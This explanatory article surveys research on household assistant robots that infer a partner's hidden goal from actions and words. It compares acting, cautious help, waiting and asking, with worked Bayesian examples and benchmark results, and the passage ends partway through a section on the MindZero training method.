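# When uncertain assistants should act, wait or ask in collaborative household tasks

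## An assistant that must help without knowing the goal

Household assistance with a hidden goal is a problem in robotics and artificial intelligence. A robot or program, the assistant, shares a home with a person, the partner, who is doing a task such as laying a table, filling a fridge or cooking. The assistant can see the room and what the partner does, but it cannot see the partner's goal and has not been told it. At each moment it has to act on a guess about the goal, help in a way that does little harm if the guess is wrong, wait, or ask.

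A partner could give the robot orders, but Patel and Chernova (2026) argue in *Robots That Take Initiative* that instructing a robot in every action is itself a burden, and they cite user studies in which people preferred a robot that learns their habits by watching. They classify assistance by how much the robot knows. A reactive robot knows the goal and how the partner will pursue it, a collaborative one knows only the goal, and an unprompted one knows neither. They argue that a robot can realistically know the exact goal only in industrial work such as repetitive assembly. At home, people often say something about what they want, but not enough to identify the goal. In the cooking example of Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the partner asks for "a quick Italian dinner", which rules out many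 meals but still leaves the robot unsure which one to help make.

Physical skill is a separate difficulty, since a robot that can carry a plate without dropping it may still take it to the wrong table. In *Where Autonomy Works*, published in February, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged laundry folding and tidying the closest to real-world use of the six household tasks they assessed. By September, the company Figure was reporting that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

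### Goals, beliefs and the hidden part of the model

A goal, in this literature, is a state of the home that the partner wants. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built an assistant for simulated apartments and wrote each goal as a list of objects, numbers and places, such as two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the kitchen table. Even definitions this simple allow many goals. Setting one of two tables for one, two or three people, with one of two kinds of glass, gives 12 goals. Loading a dishwasher with three to seven items drawn from four kinds gives 315. The five types of household task in the study allow 661 goals in total, and the assistant does not know in advance which type the partner is doing.

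A subgoal is an intermediate state on the way to a goal, such as a plate being in the partner's hand. Subgoals matter because different goals share them. For example, someone laying the kitchen table and someone laying the coffee table both need plates in hand first.

The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible goals after what it has seen and heard. Each new action by the partner shifts the belief towards the goals that would make that action sensible. To get from a belief to a decision, the assistant needs the expected value of each option, which is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability:

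expected value of an action = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × value of the action under that goal)

If help saves the partner ten steps half the time and adds four steps the other half, its expected saving is 5 − 2 = 3 steps. The assistant can also wait, which means taking no helping action for now while continuing to observe. Formal models list waiting among the assistant's actions as a "no-op".

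The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which describes step-by-step decisions mathematically. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action turns one state into another, and a reward for each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) adapts this model by hiding the partner's goal from the assistant. The partner picks a goal at the start and keeps it, while the assistant sees the state of the world and every action the partner takes. This is equivalent to having a separate decision process for each goal, all set in the same household, without the assistant knowing which one it is in. The assistant and partner take turns, and either may pass. The assistant tries to maximize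 the expected total reward, as judged from the partner's side.

An assistant that does not know the goal has to take the whole history into account, because two forks on a counter look the same whether the partner was fetching them for a meal or clearing up after one. If it knew the goal, it could decide from the present state of the room alone.

Not knowing the goal also makes the assistant's problem much harder to solve computationally. If the goal is known, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Fern and colleagues proved that when the goal is hidden, finding the best behaviour over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. No fast general method is known for problems in this class. But the proof relies on cases where the partner's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern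 and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones.

The model simplifies in other ways too. It has the assistant and the partner take turns, which people in a kitchen do not do. Puig and colleagues let both act in the same time step. Both models let the assistant observe everything in the world, but a real assistant cannot see inside a closed cupboard. Partners also change their minds. In Patel and Chernova's version, the goal can shift during the task because its value depends on things the robot cannot observe, such as hunger or fatigue.

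### What is particular to a home

The household case is interesting largely because the assistant and the partner share the same floor and objects. The partner can't use the last clean fork while the assistant is holding it, or open the dishwasher while the assistant is standing in front of it. The assistant's actions also change what the partner does next. Patel and Chernova give the example of a robot that puts a cereal bowl on the counter when the partner had meant to eat at the dining table. The partner may carry the bowl over later or just eat at the counter. An assistant that expects the original plan to continue will then also be wrong about the next step.

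Some household actions are easy to undo and others are impossible to undo. In the cooking example of Ghose and colleagues, the robot fetches a tomato for a pasta sauce, and the partner blends it. Fetching the wrong vegetable means another walk to the fridge, but once it has been blended, the vegetable is wasted. A plate on the wrong table falls between these cases, because nothing is lost but someone has to notice the mistake and carry the plate across the room. The harm from a wrong guess therefore depends heavily on how far the assistant has acted on it.

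Homes also change constantly, Rivière and Denain observe, whereas a factory can arrange its floor around its robots. A fixed script for setting the table will fail when the plates are in a different cupboard or the family eats in front of the television.

The assistant can still learn a lot about the goal by watching its partner. Puig and colleagues trace a run in which the partner is setting a kitchen table for three. At step 2 the partner walks towards the dishwasher, and the assistant rules out goals that involve the apples and salmon nearby. At step 8 the partner picks up a fork, which makes it very likely that the goal is to set a table for at least one person, and the assistant, idle until then, goes to fetch a plate. At step 10 the partner heads for the kitchen table, which shows the assistant where to put things. Waiting is a serious option in a home because the assistant can learn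 this much without asking. But as the task nears completion, there is less left to learn by watching, and the assistant can't save the partner any steps already taken.

### Simulated households

Most of the evidence on these decisions comes from simulated households, which are computer models of furnished homes where characters walk about, open things and move objects. The best-known example in this line of work is *VirtualHome*, which Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) built in a video-game engine. It has six furnished homes, each with 357 objects on average. A character follows a program, which is a list of elementary steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch. The researchers collected 2,821 programs by having online workers describe everyday activities and translate them into steps, including the ones people leave unsaid. They then animated the 12 most frequent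 actions, including walking, grabbing, opening and placing. Later versions put several characters in the same home, so that one can play the partner and another the assistant.

Researchers use simulation partly for practical reasons. Patel and Chernova call studies of proactive robots with real people "costly and risky", especially because habits take weeks to observe. In *VirtualHome*, a doctoral thesis on the simulator, Puig Fernández (2023) gives the aim as developing assistants safely and at scale before they enter real homes. The scientific reason is that measuring the benefit of help requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the assistant, which researchers can't observe in a real kitchen. In a simulator, they can run the same partner through the same task twice, once alone and once with help.

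The simulated partner in NOPA is a planning program that pursues its goal sensibly, and the assistant uses the same planner to predict the partner's moves. This favours the assistant, since real people hesitate and forget things. Puig and colleagues also had ten people control the partner's character, and they found no significant difference in how much NOPA helped. That is reassuring, but the comparison covered only ten tasks and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Patel and Chernova instead use a language model to determine whether the simulated partner accepts, undoes or redirects each of the robot's actions. They add that studies with real users should check whether this simulated partner behaves as people do.

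### Two errors and four choices

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz analyzes how an assistant should decide whether to act when it is unsure of the user's goal. The example is LookOut, an office program that read an email the user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The program could make two kinds of error, which also appear in later work on the subject. Unwanted help is acting for a goal the user does not have, and missed help is doing nothing for a goal the user does have. Horvitz assigns values to these two errors and to the two correct outcomes, then uses the values to derive a threshold probability above which acting has the higher expected value.

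Missed help leaves the partner roughly where they would have been without an assistant, whereas unwanted help can leave them worse off. Patel and Chernova score the two errors separately. A robot's move counts as a success if it lets the partner skip an action, and as unwanted help if the partner has to undo or correct it. Any action the partner carries out exactly as they would have done alone counts as missed help. This last rule is a little harsh, because partners often do several things in quick succession, and even a robot that knew all of them beforehand could not do all of them first.

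Acting and not acting are also too coarse a pair of options. LookOut could open a dialogue with the user when its estimate was middling. It could also do less: when it could not tell which day an email meant, it showed the whole week in the calendar and left the user to choose. Horvitz's principle was that a smaller service done correctly can still be an advance for the user, with less risk of costly undoing. Carried over to the home, this leaves an uncertain assistant with four choices:

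- commit to a guess and act on the most likely goal;
- give cautious help, which is useful or at least harmless under several goals;
- wait, and let the partner's next moves narrow things down;
- ask the partner a question.

### Two forks from a drawer

The four choices can be compared using a scene based on an illustration in Puig and colleagues, in which a partner picks up two forks. The assistant concludes that the partner wants two place settings but cannot tell on which table, so it hands over two plates and lets the partner decide where they go. Suppose a partner has just taken two forks from a drawer. They are most likely setting the kitchen table for two, or perhaps the coffee table. They may also have found the forks dirty and be taking them to the dishwasher, in which case nobody needs plates.

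The table shows the assistant's belief and the value of each option, measured in steps saved for the partner. A step is one simple action, such as crossing the room or picking something up. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Kitchen table for two | Coffee table for two | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant's belief** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Put two plates on the kitchen table | +10 | −8 | −8 |
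| Put two plates on the coffee table | −8 | +10 | −8 |
| Hand two plates to the partner | +6 | +6 | −2 |
| Watch first, then put the plates on the right table | +8 | +8 | no plates needed |
| Watch first, then hand the plates over | +4 | +4 | no plates needed |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask any question first | subtract 3 | subtract 3 | subtract 3 |

Putting the plates on the right table has the highest value, because it spares the partner the whole errand. If the assistant puts them where the partner does not want them, the partner loses eight steps finding, lifting and carrying them back. Handing the plates over saves less, since the partner still has to carry them to the table, but the benefit is the same for either table, and a partner bound for the dishwasher loses only the two steps it takes to put them aside. Watching first reduces the value of either kind of help by two steps,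 because the partner keeps working in the meantime. If the assistant sees that the forks are going into the dishwasher, it leaves the plates in the cupboard and the value is 0, the same as for doing nothing. Asking a question takes three steps of the partner's time and attention whatever the answer, which reduces the value of whatever the assistant does next by three steps.

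## How well-meant help gets in a partner's way

Interference is help that makes the partner spend extra effort by obstructing, undoing, duplicating or interrupting their work. Putting plates on the wrong table is interference, and so is asking a question. The simplest way to measure it is to count the extra steps or seconds the partner spends compared with doing the task alone. Comparing simulated runs with and without the assistant gives only the net difference, which combines the steps the assistant saved with those it wasted. If the partner needs 40 steps alone and 36 with the assistant, the assistant may have saved four steps and wasted none, or it may have saved 14 and wasted ten. Someone has to go through the log, the step-by-step record of what each of them did, to find out which.

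### Five kinds of interference

| Interference | Household example | Sign in the log | Price in partner steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing finished work | The partner has laid two forks, and the assistant puts them in the dishwasher | Part of the goal becomes true through the partner's action and false through the assistant's | Steps to fetch the forks and lay them again |
| Moving or holding a needed object | The assistant takes the plates to the coffee table when the partner wants them in the kitchen | The partner opens one cupboard after another, or stands waiting for the object | Steps spent searching, waiting and carrying (8 in the running example) |
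| Blocking | The assistant rinses a glass while the partner needs the sink | The partner stays on one spot, or walks further than the shortest route | Steps spent waiting, plus the extra length of the detour |
| Duplicating work | Both bring two plates to a table for two | Both pick up the same kind of object for the same place | Steps to put the spare plates aside (2 in the running example) |
| Interrupting | The assistant asks about glasses while the partner is measuring rice | The partner's actions stop when the assistant speaks or arrives | The pause, plus any steps the partner repeats (3 for a question in the running example) |

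When the assistant undoes a partner's work, only the repair counts as a loss, because the partner would have laid the forks once anyway. Here the repair takes about seven steps: walking to the dishwasher, opening it, picking up each fork, walking back and putting each one down. If the assistant still mistakes the forks for dirty ones, it will clear them again, and the extra work keeps growing until one of the two gives up. A simulator stores the partner's true goal, so it can detect undoing exactly. In a real home, the best available sign is that the partner soon reverses something the assistant did.

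Moving an object wastes more of a partner's time when they don't see it happen. A partner who was in another room when the plates went to the coffee table will look in the usual cupboard and then in several others, while one who saw the move only has to carry them back. The extra work can appear in the log long after the move that caused it. The NOPA assistant of Puig and colleagues limits this problem by returning objects that turn out not to be needed.

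The harm from blocking a partner depends on how waiting compares with walking around. In one simulated kitchen, each time step carries a penalty of 1 and moving adds 0.1, so waiting three steps for the sink adds up to 3 and a three-step detour to 3.3. The extra penalty for moving should be much larger for a partner who walks with difficulty or is carrying a hot pan.

When an assistant repeats work its partner has already done, such as setting out plates, it mostly just misses a chance to help with something else, and the only extra work is putting the spare plates away. Duplication can do more damage in cooking, where two people who each salt the soup will spoil it.

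Interruption is the hardest of these problems to detect in a log, because steps measure movement and not attention. *Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research on "resumption costs", the effort of getting back into a task after a break. A robot that rolls past at the wrong moment may make the partner lose count of the spoonfuls without causing a visible pause. Counting every question as three steps is a simplification, since a question is less disruptive while the partner is waiting for the kettle.

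### A capable assistant with the wrong goal

The best-known evidence on undoing comes from *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), which uses VirtualHome and divides the assistant's job into two stages. In the Watch stage, the assistant sees one demonstration of the partner completing a task alone. In the Help stage, the two are in a different apartment, and the assistant has to help the partner reach the same goal in as few steps as possible. Each goal is again a list of objects and places, with two to eight parts. The partner, again a planning program, sees only the room it is in and cannot see into closed containers. A run fails if the goal is not complete after 250 steps.

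A neural network inferred the goal from the demonstration. On 100 test tasks, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.96, which means that 85% of the goal parts it named were correct and that it found 96% of the true ones. The assistant then needed a way to turn the goal into actions, and the study compared four:

- a planner that searches through possible sequences of subgoals, picks the next one, and works backwards from it to find the actions;
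- a hybrid, in which a policy learned by trial and error picks the subgoal and a planner finds the actions;
- a system that learns both levels;
- an assistant that acts at random.

The planner helped most when it had the true goal. Both the planner and the hybrid still helped effectively with inferred goals. The fully learned system did no better than random actions, because it usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place.

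Puig and Shu's team also tested the planner with a random goal. It left the partner worse off than working alone and often undid what the partner had done. Its goal conflicted with the partner's in 40% of all runs, and in 65% of those that involved putting away groceries or setting out a meal. Skill at carrying out plans made a wrong goal more harmful, since the assistant that acted at random made no significant difference. That assistant even helped now and then by opening a cupboard, which let the partner see inside.

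The planner did better with the true goal than with an inferred one, but this gap is harder to interpret. When the planner had the true goal, it also had access to the partner's plan and left out whichever subgoal the partner was about to pursue. Its advantage therefore comes partly from having the true goal and partly from having information about the partner's next move.

A second test set combined two activities in one task, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. Precision fell to 0.68 and recall to 0.64. The partner alone finished 95.4% of these tasks, but with the planner's help only 88.6%. Yet the assistant still achieved a positive speedup, which the study calculates as

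speedup = (steps taken alone ÷ steps taken together) − 1

The average was 0.21, meaning the partner would have needed about 21% more steps alone. The assistant made the work faster on average but also caused some tasks to fail, which the average speed alone would not have shown.

These scores are out of date. The programs are from 2020, and *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of the field, treats the test as an early benchmark. The scores are less instructive than a weakness in the design, which was that the assistant chose a goal after the demonstration and never reconsidered it, even when the partner kept putting things back. Puig and Shu's team concluded that an assistant should take such a correction as evidence that it has the wrong goal.

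In *Watch-And-Help*, 12 people controlled the partner's character in 90 trials, and the assistants ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated partner. But people working with the random-goal assistant completed more tasks than the simulated partner had, because they noticed the conflict and finished other subgoals first, while the simulated partner kept competing for the same objects. Tests with a simulated partner that cannot adapt will therefore overstate how often bad help makes a task fail. Human partners still have the extra work of planning around the assistant.

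### The right goal and the wrong place to stand

An assistant that knows its partner's goal for certain can still get in the way, because the goal doesn't determine what the partner will do next, which way they will walk, or which tap or drawer they will need. For example, if the partner wants the kitchen table set, the assistant might take a dirty plate to the sink just as the partner arrives to fill a water jug, and the partner has to wait. In Watch-And-Help, the assistant sometimes blocked the partner by accident because its planner chose subgoals without working out where either of them would walk.

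Cooperative cooking games are useful for studying this problem because both players know the goal from the start. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. They score 20 points per soup and try to serve as many as possible. The five kitchens pose different difficulties. One is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can make a soup alone.

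Carroll and colleagues studied self-play, a method in which a program learns by playing with copies of itself. The program learns to play as if its partner will act as it does. In a competitive game like chess this does little harm, since an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move hurts both players. For example, the program may be standing at a half-full pot when a soup is ready in another one. The quickest plan is for the human to add the missing onion while the program serves the soup. If the human goes for a plate instead and the program still follows that plan, both set off to serve the same soup.

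To test the idea, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the data to build a model that imitates human players, and trained a program to cook with that model. They used the other half to build a second imitation model, which served as the test partner. Programs trained by self-play did very well with themselves but far worse with the test partner. The program trained with the first imitation model did much better with the test partner.

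The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when 60 people each played with one of three programs in all five kitchens. The program trained with the human model scored higher than both self-play programs in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

Carroll and colleagues also describe what went wrong, though they label these observations as speculation. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people coming the other way until the human yielded. In a kitchen with two pots, a self-play program used only one of them, and it stood waiting for the human to serve soup from that pot while the human was filling the other. In the cramped kitchen, the programs kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing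 in it, and people learned to keep clear. Scores rise when people make room for the assistant in this way.

The results have another possible explanation. The human model behaves less predictably than a trained program, so practising with it might have prepared the cook for more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely but do not rule it out. They had also trained programs with a varied population of partners, which should have had a similar effect, and those programs showed the same faults. A human model is also not always safe to rely on. A planner that used the first imitation model got stuck in loops with the second, although both came from recordings of people in the same kitchens. Researchers still use this kind of test. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), for example, paired its programs with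 a simulated human player in five kitchens.

### Working out which job the partner has taken

The programs in Carroll's study learned about partners before the game and did not revise their picture of a particular partner during it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, took the opposite approach. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, needs no training with partners and infers during the task what each cook is doing. The cooks all know the recipe but cannot talk to each other. They have to divide up the subtasks, which are pieces of work such as chopping the tomato or putting it on a plate. Each cook using the method goes through these steps:

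1. It lists the subtasks that can start now. Nobody can plate a chopped tomato before someone has chopped it.
2. It lists every way of assigning the cooks to those subtasks. Two cooks and two subtasks give four assignments, two of which have both cooks working on the same thing.
3. It gives each assignment a starting probability, which is higher for subtasks that the cooks could finish sooner.
4. After every time step, it works out how sensible each cook's move was under each assignment and updates the probabilities.
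5. It picks the most probable assignment and takes on its own part.
6. It plans its next move. If the other cook has a different subtask, it predicts where that cook will go and plans around them. If both have the same subtask, it plans as though one controller were moving both cooks, and carries out its own share. This is how the cooks come to pass food across a counter.

The cook then returns to step 4. Whenever someone finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible, the cook goes back to step 1 and starts with fresh probabilities.

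Step 4 is a case of inverse planning, the name for inferring an aim from the actions it would make sensible. The method calculates how useful each possible move would be for a subtask, a number written Q, and turns it into a probability:

probability of a move, given a subtask = exp(β × Q of that move) ÷ sum of exp(β × Q) over all possible moves

The number β sets how reliably cooks are assumed to choose the best move. A value of 0 means random moves, and a very high value means perfect ones. Wu and colleagues used 1.3, which allows for some mistakes. To update the probability of an assignment, the method multiplies its old probability by the probability of each cook's move, then rescales the probabilities of all assignments so they add up to 1.

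The same calculation works for setting a table. Suppose the plates and glasses are still missing, and each of the four assignments starts with a probability of 0.25. The partner steps towards the plates and the assistant steps towards the glasses. Assume a step towards an object has probability 0.6 if the agent taking it is fetching that object, and 0.2 if they are fetching the other one.

| Assignment | Start | After one step | After two such steps |
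|---|---|---|---|
| Partner plates, assistant glasses | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Both plates | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Both glasses | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Partner glasses, assistant plates | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The assistant also counts its own steps as evidence, even though it knows what it intended. Each cook reasons only from what an onlooker could see, so two cooks using the method tend to reach the same conclusion about who is doing what.

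Wu and colleagues tested the method with three salad-type recipes in three small kitchens, one of which was split by a counter that neither cook could cross. They compared it with four simpler methods, and all the cooks in a team used the same method. Besides time, they measured "shuffles", actions that cancel the one before, such as stepping left and then right or picking something up and putting it back. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows two cooks who want to pass each other but keep stepping to the same side at the same moment. Shuffles in a log are therefore a useful sign of blocking. The table gives averages over all nine combinations of kitchen and recipe.

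| Method | Time steps, two cooks | Shuffles, two cooks | Time steps, three cooks | Shuffles, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 1.01 | 34.5 | 1.64 |
| Same starting probabilities, no updating | 37.6 | 2.64 | 41.3 | 1.55 |
| Equal starting probabilities, with updating | 50.4 | 5.32 | 56.8 | 5.02 |
| Cooks never share a subtask | 71.6 | 13.08 | 67.2 | 4.94 |
| Each cook ignores the others | 71.1 | 17.17 | 75.9 | 12.04 |

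Teams of cooks who ignored each other took twice as long as teams using Bayesian Delegation and completed only 57% of the subtasks, compared with 98%. Part of this gap comes from the divided kitchen, where the cooks must pass food across the counter, a kind of cooperation that the two weakest methods cannot represent.

With two cooks, a method that never updated its starting probabilities was only about two steps slower than one that did. Updating helped more with three cooks, where it saved about seven steps, and in recipes that cooks can complete in several orders. So for an assistant with one partner, a sensible first guess about who will do what may prevent much of the interference.

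Bayesian Delegation's advantage over the version with equal starting probabilities also narrowed with unfamiliar partners. When Wu and colleagues paired each method with all the others, the two averaged 48.3 and 48.8 steps, which is too close to separate them. Cooks who ignored their partners took far more steps, averaging 63.4.

No person cooked with any of these programs, but Wu and colleagues asked people to watch six scenes and judge which subtask each cook was working on. The judgments of the 45 participants in the analysis matched Bayesian Delegation more closely than the other methods. This supports the method as a model of how people read each other's actions, but it doesn't show that people would find it a good kitchen partner. A cook using the method also can't detect when it has finished its part of a shared subtask, such as passing the lettuce, and the rest is up to the other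 cook. A household assistant with this fault might hand over the plates and then remain standing between its partner and the table.

### Help that is never allowed to intrude

Zhang and colleagues prohibit interference. In their benchmark, released in May 2026, the partner's plan is fixed and comes first. The robot may not interrupt, ask questions or do anything that requires the partner's attention. It receives the plan as a list of steps: find a tomato, take it to the sink, wash it, bring it to the counter, bring a knife, cut. It then chooses a helpful action and the step at which to do it, such as putting the knife on the counter before the partner needs it. It can also choose to do nothing.

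The benchmark covers kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and bathrooms in a household simulator, with 118 kinds of object. A language model wrote 2,000 training episodes. Trained researchers then checked them and marked the best moments to help. Of these episodes, 75% contain one such moment, 20% contain two and 5% contain none, so the robot also has to learn when to leave the partner alone.

Zhang and colleagues' method first narrows the robot's options to the 20 actions closest in meaning to the partner's steps. A trained model then scores every pairing of a step with an action, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring action. It must not take a space or object that the partner needs, so it works alongside the partner or between their steps.

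On seven test tasks, this saved the partner an average of 29.4 simulator steps, and 95.0% of the tasks succeeded. The best alternative, which prompted the language model GPT-4 to read the problem twice, saved 20.1 steps with 91.7% success. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current language models could do. In a more informative test, on the tomato task, the saving fell from 29 steps to 19 when the model scored actions without considering the partner's step at the same time, so the timing of an action mattered as well as the choice.

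The benchmark measures steps saved, tasks completed, and how often the robot's choice matches the researchers' (81.3% of the time), but not how often the robot interrupts. The ban on blocking is a rule for carrying out actions, and the scores do not measure how well a robot would follow it beside a person who moves unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, which brought a bin to someone peeling an apple and helped someone else clear a table. These demonstrations showed that the system can work on a real robot, but there were too few to measure how often it would get in the way.

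The strict rule makes sense for someone who is busy and knows what they are doing, but it is workable only because the benchmark removes the main source of doubt by giving the robot the partner's whole plan in advance and never changing it. Zhang and colleagues leave changing plans and limited visibility to future work. The step count also assumes that the partner skips whatever the robot has already done. A real partner would first have to notice the knife on the counter, which takes a little of the attention the rule is meant to protect.

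An assistant that is unsure of the goal would lose some of its best options under this rule. It could not hand the partner two plates and let them choose the table, because the partner would have to stop to take the plates. It could not ask which table the partner meant. It also could not warn a partner who was about to set the table with dirty plates.

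## Estimating the partner's goal from actions and words

An assistant that does not know its partner's plan has to estimate the goal from what the partner does and says. To support a decision, the estimate must give a probability to each of several possible goals. In the running example, the best guess is the kitchen table, with a probability of 0.5, so putting the plates there has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the probability were 0.95, the best guess would be the same but the chance of error would be only 5%. An assistant that keeps only its best guess cannot distinguish these cases.

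The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that goals given a probability of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. The assistant needs them while there is still work left to help with. BALI, the cooking method of Ghose and colleagues, took 12 to 14 seconds per step in trials with a real robot, and most people could fetch the plates themselves in that time.

### How one action changes the belief

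An assistant can update its belief about goals in the same way that Bayesian Delegation updates its assignments. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(latest action | g)

Here g is a possible goal, P(g) is its probability before the latest action, and P(latest action | g), the likelihood, is the probability that a partner with that goal would take that action. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the assistant still has to rescale the results to sum to 1.

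Suppose the three goals in the running example start equally likely, and the partner takes two forks from the drawer and then steps towards the coffee table.

| | Kitchen table | Coffee table | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Likelihood of taking two forks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Belief after the forks** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of a step towards the coffee table | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
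| Belief × likelihood | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| **Belief after the step** | 0.161 | 0.774 | 0.065 |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Values of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.01 for the step would have led to the same belief.

The likelihoods usually come from the same formula that Bayesian Delegation uses for a cook's moves, known as the Boltzmann model of a near-rational partner. For household goals, Q can simply be minus the number of steps the partner would need to reach the goal if they started with that action. The belief then depends heavily on β, the rationality parameter. Suppose the partner can step towards either table or the dishwasher, and a step the wrong way costs two extra steps, one out and one back. The likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1 in the example then correspond to a β of about 1.04. Other values would have led to quite different beliefs after the same step:

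| β | Likelihood of the step if the goal is the coffee table | Likelihood under each other goal | Kitchen table | Coffee table | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.330 | 0.538 | 0.132 |
| 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.161 | 0.774 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.959 | 0.012 |

When β is 0, the assistant learns nothing from the step, while at 2, a single absent-minded step makes it almost certain that the goal is the coffee table. Since people differ in how directly they pursue their goals, an assistant can also treat β as unknown and estimate it along with the goal.

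### Making sense of an ambiguous request

Partners also talk, but what they say is often incomplete. In one VirtualHome scene, the partner puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the plates make it clear that the partner wants three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that makes this kind of inference.

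CLIPS models the partner as someone who plans for both of them. The partner works out a joint plan for reaching the goal, starts on their own share, expects the assistant to do the rest, and may mention part of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes such a plan and picks out the actions a person would be likely to mention, such as fetching an item. It combines these into short commands, and a language model estimates how probable the partner's exact words would be as a way of expressing each command. The update then has one more factor:

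P(g, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(g, plan) × P(latest action | plan) × P(latest words | plan)

In the running example, suppose the partner steps towards the coffee table and then asks for "the plates". If those words are 30 times as likely from someone setting either table as from someone loading the dishwasher, the belief moves from 0.161, 0.774 and 0.065 to 0.172, 0.826 and 0.002. The request makes the dishwasher very unlikely, but only the partner's movements favour one table over the other.

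CLIPS leaves out the assistant's own actions when updating its estimate of the partner's goal, whereas Bayesian Delegation includes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that including them can mislead an assistant that is part of the scene. If the assistant has been idle so far, it may conclude that the partner's goal requires no help.

The study tested CLIPS on 25 household problems about setting a table, preparing food or serving drinks, each with 6 to 12 possible goals. It also used 30 puzzles in which the partner wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. It compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, with a literal method that carried out the request without considering the partner's goal, and, in the puzzles, with GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can read images. In the table, a relative plan length of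 1.30 means that reaching the goal took 30% more steps than with CLIPS.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | Same, household | Relative plan length, puzzles | Same, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | none | none | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

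A perfect score was impossible because some scenes remain ambiguous even with all the evidence. When 100 people judged the puzzles, they gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their answers had a correlation of 0.93 with those of CLIPS. CLIPS also handled requests that asked for too little. When the partner asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, it fetched both. In all these cases, CLIPS used context to resolve the ambiguity and didn't ask a question.

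CLIPS's advantage over the actions-only version depends on when the assistant stops updating its belief. In the main test, each method fixed its belief after the last instruction. When the actions-only version kept updating, its relative plan length in the household problems fell from 1.30 to 1.03, so it was almost as fast as CLIPS had been. In the puzzles it fell from 1.68 to 1.15. Much of the benefit of using words therefore came from letting the assistant infer the partner's goal sooner than it could from actions alone.

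The researchers wrote the scenes to test this kind of inference, so the scores don't show how often context would make a request clear in an ordinary kitchen. CLIPS also checks every possible goal, which is practical for a dozen goals but not for an open-ended set.

### Training a small model to keep several guesses

A language model can propose goals, so nobody has to list them all in advance. BALI does this from a partner's words and actions. In 967 simulated cooking runs, without asking any questions, BALI first guessed the right recipe about 20% of the way through and made its last wrong guess at about 60%. Between those points, an assistant acting on BALI's best guess would sometimes have helped with the wrong dish, even though BALI had already guessed the right one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that splitting a language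 model's belief into separate parts improved it substantially.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, address speed and stability by training a small language model to produce several goals and their probabilities in one go. Nobody has to tell the model the true goals during training. It sees recorded behaviour, proposes goals g with probabilities q, and receives a reward:

reward = sum of q × [log P(actions | g) + log P(g)] − sum of q × log q

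The first sum is high when the proposed goals are plausible and make the partner's actions sensible. The second part, the entropy bonus, is higher when the model spreads its probability over several goals. The forks show how the two work together. With equal starting probabilities and the same likelihoods as before, three possible answers would score as follows:

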